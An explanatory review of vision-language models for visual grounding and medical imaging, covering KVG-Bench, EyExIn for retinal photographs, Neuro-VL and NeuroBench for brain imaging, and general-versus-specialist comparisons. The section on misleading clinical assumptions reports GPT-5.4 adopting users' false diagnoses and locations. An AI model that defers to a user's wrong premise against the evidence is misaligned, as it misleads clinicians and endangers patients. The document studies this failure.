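A model with no knowledge of airliners can still draw an accurate box around one. On KVG-Bench, boxing an object at random would score at most about 40%, because it would get about one question right per picture, and the benchmark has 1,336 questions on 531 pictures. Two specialist detectors, GroundingDINO 1.6 Pro and DINO-X, scored 35.3% and 41.7%, about what one would expect if they could find the objects but not tell them apart. Training raised Qwen2-VL's score from roughly 12 points above guessing to 22 points above it.

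A stricter score would reduce the effect of luck by counting a picture as correct only if the model boxed every object it was asked about. To test perception separately, researchers could ask about distinguishing features, such as whether a bird's tail is slightly or deeply forked, without giving any names. If training improved the boxes but not these answers, the model would have learned to make better use of what it already saw without improving its perception.

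Ma and colleagues have some evidence that knowledge was involved. They asked the original model to list each object's distinguishing features and checked the lists against Wikipedia. Training helped more with objects the model had described correctly. This fits their explanation, but well-known species also appear in more photographs, so the model may simply find them easier to recognise. They also found correct answers that followed incorrect reasoning, which counts against the view that facts guide how the model looks. They suggest that having some reasoning matters more than whether it is true.

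Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often a model knows the name but gets the box wrong in *KARL*, a later version of the paper. They turned each KVG-Bench question into a naming question with four options and gave both versions to Qwen3-VL 8B. In 22.9% of cases the model chose the right name but drew the wrong box, and in 11.1% it did the reverse. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know a name, luck would account for about 7 of the 22.9 points, leaving about 16 in which it knew the name but drew the wrong box.

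However, the same model could not reliably recognise 66% of the species and types in the training data, so for most of them it lacked the visual knowledge it was assumed to have but not use.

With this newer base model, training raised the overall score from 57.2% to 68.4%. New categories improved by 12.5 points, slightly more than familiar ones, which is much stronger evidence of transfer than the earlier version provided. Training on the worked reasoning alone raised the score to 66.9%, most of the total gain. Adding ordinary reinforcement learning brought no further improvement, while a version with larger rewards for poorly known objects added 1.5 points. Ma and colleagues chose the reward settings by their KVG-Bench scores, so the 1.5-point gain is probably slightly inflated.

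Fine-tuning may help less with more basic perception. *Do You See Me* reports that fine-tuning brought only modest gains on simple visual tasks, where people averaged 96% and the best models averaged less than 50%.

### Small signs in retinal photographs

An eye specialist examining a photograph of the retina may look for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that can be an early sign of diabetic eye disease. In *Deep Expert Injection for Anchoring Retinal VLMs with Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that general models fail at this task for two reasons. They argue that an encoder trained on everyday pictures captures very little information about such small signs, and that the language model then follows patterns typical of medical text instead of the little visual evidence it receives.

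Their system, EyExIn, starts from Qwen2.5-VL 7B. To improve perception, Lu and colleagues added a second encoder that had already learned from retinal photographs. For each patch of the image, EyExIn mixes the two encoders' vectors:

mixed = (1 − α) × general + α × retinal.

A small network sets α, the retinal encoder's share of the mixed vector, between 0 and 1. For example, α might be 0.9 where there may be a tiny bleed. A low α elsewhere preserves the general encoder's information about colour and anatomy. Unlike IVE, EyExIn adds an encoder without adding image tokens, so extra tokens can't explain its gain.

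To stop language habits from taking over, EyExIn adds the mixed vectors again at the image tokens' positions in intermediate layers of the language model:

new vector = old vector + tanh(γ) × g × mixed.

Here g is a number between 0 and 1 that another small network computes for each token from its current vector and the mixed one. It should be high where visual evidence has faded. As in Flamingo's gates, γ starts at zero, and training adjusts it separately for each layer.

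Lu and colleagues trained the system on 150,000 retinal photographs and their reports, using LoRA for the language model. They then used TM4K, a private set of 4,022 photographs in 21 diagnostic categories, to test versions of the system with different parts. Recall is the share of cases of a disease that the model finds, and precision is the share of its diagnoses of that disease that are right. The scores are averages over the categories, so rare diseases count as much as common ones.

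| Version | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL | 55.7 | 69.1 | 51.2 |
| With retinal encoder, vectors simply added | 64.2 | 81.3 | 55.1 |
| With retinal encoder, vectors mixed using α | 71.5 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Mixed vectors also added to every image token in later layers | 74.1 | 82.2 | 69.8 |
| The same, but weighted by g (EyExIn) | 78.1 | 82.4 | 77.3 |

The retinal encoder and the mixing account for 15.7 of the 22.4 points gained in F1, so poor perception seems to have been the larger problem. When the encoder was added without mixing, the system found many more cases of disease, but about 45% of its diagnoses were still wrong, averaged over the categories. Mixing the vectors reduced this to about 32%, although the system then missed slightly more cases. The model may not have needed a retinal encoder, though, because that encoder continued to learn during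 training while the general one stayed fixed. Training the general encoder on the same photographs would show how much of the gain came from the retinal encoder's earlier training on retinas.

The additions in later layers contributed another 6.6 points, which is consistent with the idea that visual evidence fades but doesn't establish it. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower precision without g to indiscriminate additions disrupting grammatical tokens. But their formula changes only image tokens, so any effect on those would have to be indirect. Swapping in another patient's photograph would test more directly whether the final system depends less on language habits.

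These are the F1 scores on multiple-choice questions:

| Test set | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL | EyExIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TM4K (21 categories) | 15.9 | 38.0 | 55.7 | 78.1 |
| JSIEC (39) | 21.2 | 43.3 | 45.0 | 80.7 |
| Retina (3) | 56.6 | 65.7 | 54.6 | 71.3 |
| ODIR (7) | 29.1 | 29.5 | 42.8 | 60.1 |

EyExIn did best on all four tests. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same photographs was much less reliable. The fine-tuned model easily beat Gemini 3 Pro on TM4K but lost to it on Retina, and on open-ended questions about JSIEC it scored 14.0 to Gemini's 30.8. No eye specialists took the tests, so it isn't known how close a score of 78.1 is to a clinician's.

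### Nearly a million brain-imaging studies

Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, instead attribute general models' weakness in medicine to their developers' lack of access to private clinical images. Most of the team works at the University of Michigan, whose hospitals had 961,683 brain, head and neck examinations from about 440,000 patients, each with a radiologist's report. An examination can include several three-dimensional scans made up of hundreds of slices. The team trained a model called Neuro-VL on 911,506 of the examinations.

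Its vision encoder applies attention within neighbouring slices, within each scan and across the whole examination. The encoder learned to match examinations with summaries of their reports and with single sentences from those summaries. A single sentence often describes one small finding, so matching at this level should help the encoder retain details that ordinary captions leave out. Zhao and colleagues then connected the encoder to an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model and trained the whole system on 740,000 questions and answers that GPT-5 models had written from the reports. They used another 230,000 examples to train it to compare a patient's earlier and later scans.

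Specialists tested each version and found faults, which Zhao and colleagues tried to correct with more training. Early versions were sensitive to the wording of multiple-choice options, so the researchers trained the model to describe its findings before answering. Later, the model described types of scan it hadn't received, so they trained it to begin by listing the scans it had received.

Their benchmark, NeuroBench, has 31,975 questions about the location, appearance and diagnosis of abnormalities. The images come from Michigan and from 24 public datasets covering 21 countries. Across 17 groups of questions, Neuro-VL beat the general models GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B by an average of 15.9 and 16.9 points. It beat NeuroVFM, an earlier model for brain imaging, by 23.0 points.

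Neuro-VL's lead was even larger over four other open models, including Qwen3-VL 235B and the medical models MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med 1.5. On children's scans, Neuro-VL scored 89.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 61.8%. The gap was smaller when the models had to judge how a disease had developed between two examinations, with Neuro-VL scoring 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scoring 86.5%. A language model also compared their written reports with the radiologist's original, and chose Neuro-VL's 2.4 times as often as GPT-5.4's.

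Some of Neuro-VL's lead may come from training on similar questions, because GPT-5 models wrote both the training questions and many of the test questions from radiology reports. A text-only model has outscored radiologists on chest X-ray questions by learning patterns in the questions, so it would help to know how Neuro-VL scores on NeuroBench without the scans. This is less of a concern for the public datasets without reports, where the answers came from diagnostic labels and outlines of the abnormalities. The comparison with NeuroVFM is also uneven, because NeuroVFM only writes findings and GPT-5.4 had to answer the questions from them.

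In a more direct test of perception, Neuro-VL estimated the dimensions of brain tumours with an average error of 7 to 9 millimetres, depending on the direction.

### Misleading clinical assumptions

A doctor may ask a model to describe "the abscess on the left" when there isn't one. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 320 normal examinations. They also used 246 scans showing either a glioma, a type of brain tumour, or an infarct, the damage from a blocked blood vessel. The table shows how often each model's answer agreed with the scan:

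| Scan and prompt | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, neutral request | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Normal, prompt assumes a disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Normal, prompt assumes a disease and its location | 97.3% | 51.4% |
| Abnormal, prompt gives the correct diagnosis | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Abnormal, prompt gives the wrong diagnosis | 90.2% | 44.5% |
| Abnormal, prompt gives the correct location | 100% | 100% |
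| Abnormal, prompt gives the wrong location | 91.5% | 57.7% |

This is a good test of whether a model relies on the image, because the prompt and the scan point to different answers. Neuro-VL did well both when the user's diagnosis was correct and when it was wrong. A model that repeated the user's diagnosis would have failed when it was wrong, and one that always contradicted the user would have failed when it was correct.

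Better perception explains only part of the difference. GPT-5.4 was right on 87.7% of the normal scans when the request was neutral, so many of its later errors must have come from accepting the user's assumption. Zhao and colleagues had trained Neuro-VL to resist such assumptions by pairing questions about one patient with another patient's scans and writing answers that corrected the mistake. The same training might also help a general model.

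Less direct hints caused fewer errors. When a misleading history came before a neutral request, GPT-5.4 still identified the type of abnormality 70% to 86% of the time, compared with 87% to 96% for Neuro-VL. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) examines a related effect in 12 open models, whose clinical predictions can shift when the prompt merely mentions brain scans.

### Whether general models will catch up

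One objection to this training is that the next general model will do as well without it. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. General models have improved at radiology. In September 2025, every major model scored below trainee radiologists on the first version of Radiology's Last Exam, a set of difficult cases. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that Gemini 3 Pro later scored 51%, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists.

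The second version also accounts for a model's confidence in its answers and allows "I don't know" as an answer. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models scored 758.

Models with medical training do not always outperform general models. In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026), the general model Qwen3-VL 8B scored highest of ten models, with 72.9%, ahead of LLaVA-Med and two versions of MedGemma. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on photographs of wounds. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, and neither version of MedGemma beat Gemma 3, a general model from the same company.

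Training for clinical reasoning hasn't brought small models close to Gemini 3 Pro either. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MMedExpert-R1* that medical models perceive well enough but can't reason like clinicians. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 3,900 worked examples, about 600 of them with images. It scored 27.5% on the image questions in MedXpertQA, not far above guessing. In Asadi and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.8% with images.

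General models do much worse when an answer depends on subtle visual differences. The dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, gave three models two photographs of each of 200 skin lesions, all with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. The models had to choose among six diagnoses:

| Model | Correct diagnoses (of 200) | Melanomas identified (of 30) |
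|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 84 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85 | 11 |
| Inception v3, fine-tuned | 125 | 13 |

Lynch fine-tuned Inception v3, an image classifier that Google published in 2015, on 68,011 skin images in about 20 minutes. It had some advantage because its training images came from the same public archive as the test images, though Lynch removed every photograph of the patients in the test. The general models had no examples to learn from, and examples had considerably improved older models' scores on skin lesions. The general models also gave some diagnoses too often. GPT-6 Astra diagnosed basal cell carcinoma 75 times when there were 25 cases, and 14 of those 75 lesions were melanomas.

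General models still trail even a ten-year-old network on some tasks. They tend to beat small medical models on questions that depend on broad knowledge and reasoning, but models trained on a large collection of one type of image are still clearly better at recognising what those images show. If a developer of general models closed that gap by obtaining hospital scans, it would support Zhao and colleagues' view that the models fell short because they lacked clinical data.

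Specialist models also benefit from progress in general ones. Neuro-VL uses a general language model, and GPT-5 models wrote its training questions. *Super-Generalist* (2026) found that a broad medical model for abdominal CT scans did better when combined with specialist models. The combined system's average AUC was 90.1%, compared with 84.9% for the best broad model alone. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a disease above a random one without it.

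Comparisons between models and clinicians depend a good deal on which clinicians take part. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three qualified radiologists read the same 80 difficult chest X-rays and scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%, so a model could beat one radiologist and lose clearly to another. All 80 images contained the finding in question, so a system that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

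### Data, access and lost generality

Neuro-VL required relatively little computing compared with the work of building its dataset. Training took about 2,600 GPU hours, or less than two weeks on eight GPUs. Michigan's hospitals had accumulated the examinations over 30 years, and radiologists had written a report on each one. Ma and colleagues needed far less effort to build their dataset, since they could reuse public photographs and have other models generate the boxes and the reasoning. That is harder to do in medicine, where a general model's labels may contain the errors that the training is meant to correct.

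Other researchers can download Neuro-VL and its benchmark for non-commercial use and test the model on their own patients. Michigan's scans remain private, so outside researchers can't retrain the model from the original data to find out which parts of the training mattered. All the published tests used past examinations. Zhao and colleagues are now studying how clinicians work with the model and plan to test it on new patients.

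Specialisation also restricts what a model can do. Neuro-VL's training covered CT and structural MRI of the head and neck, but not PET or functional MRI. The model can't look up a patient's records or consult a guideline. Lynch's classifier is small enough to run in a phone's browser, but it can only choose from its list of diagnoses and can't discuss a case or explain what it saw.
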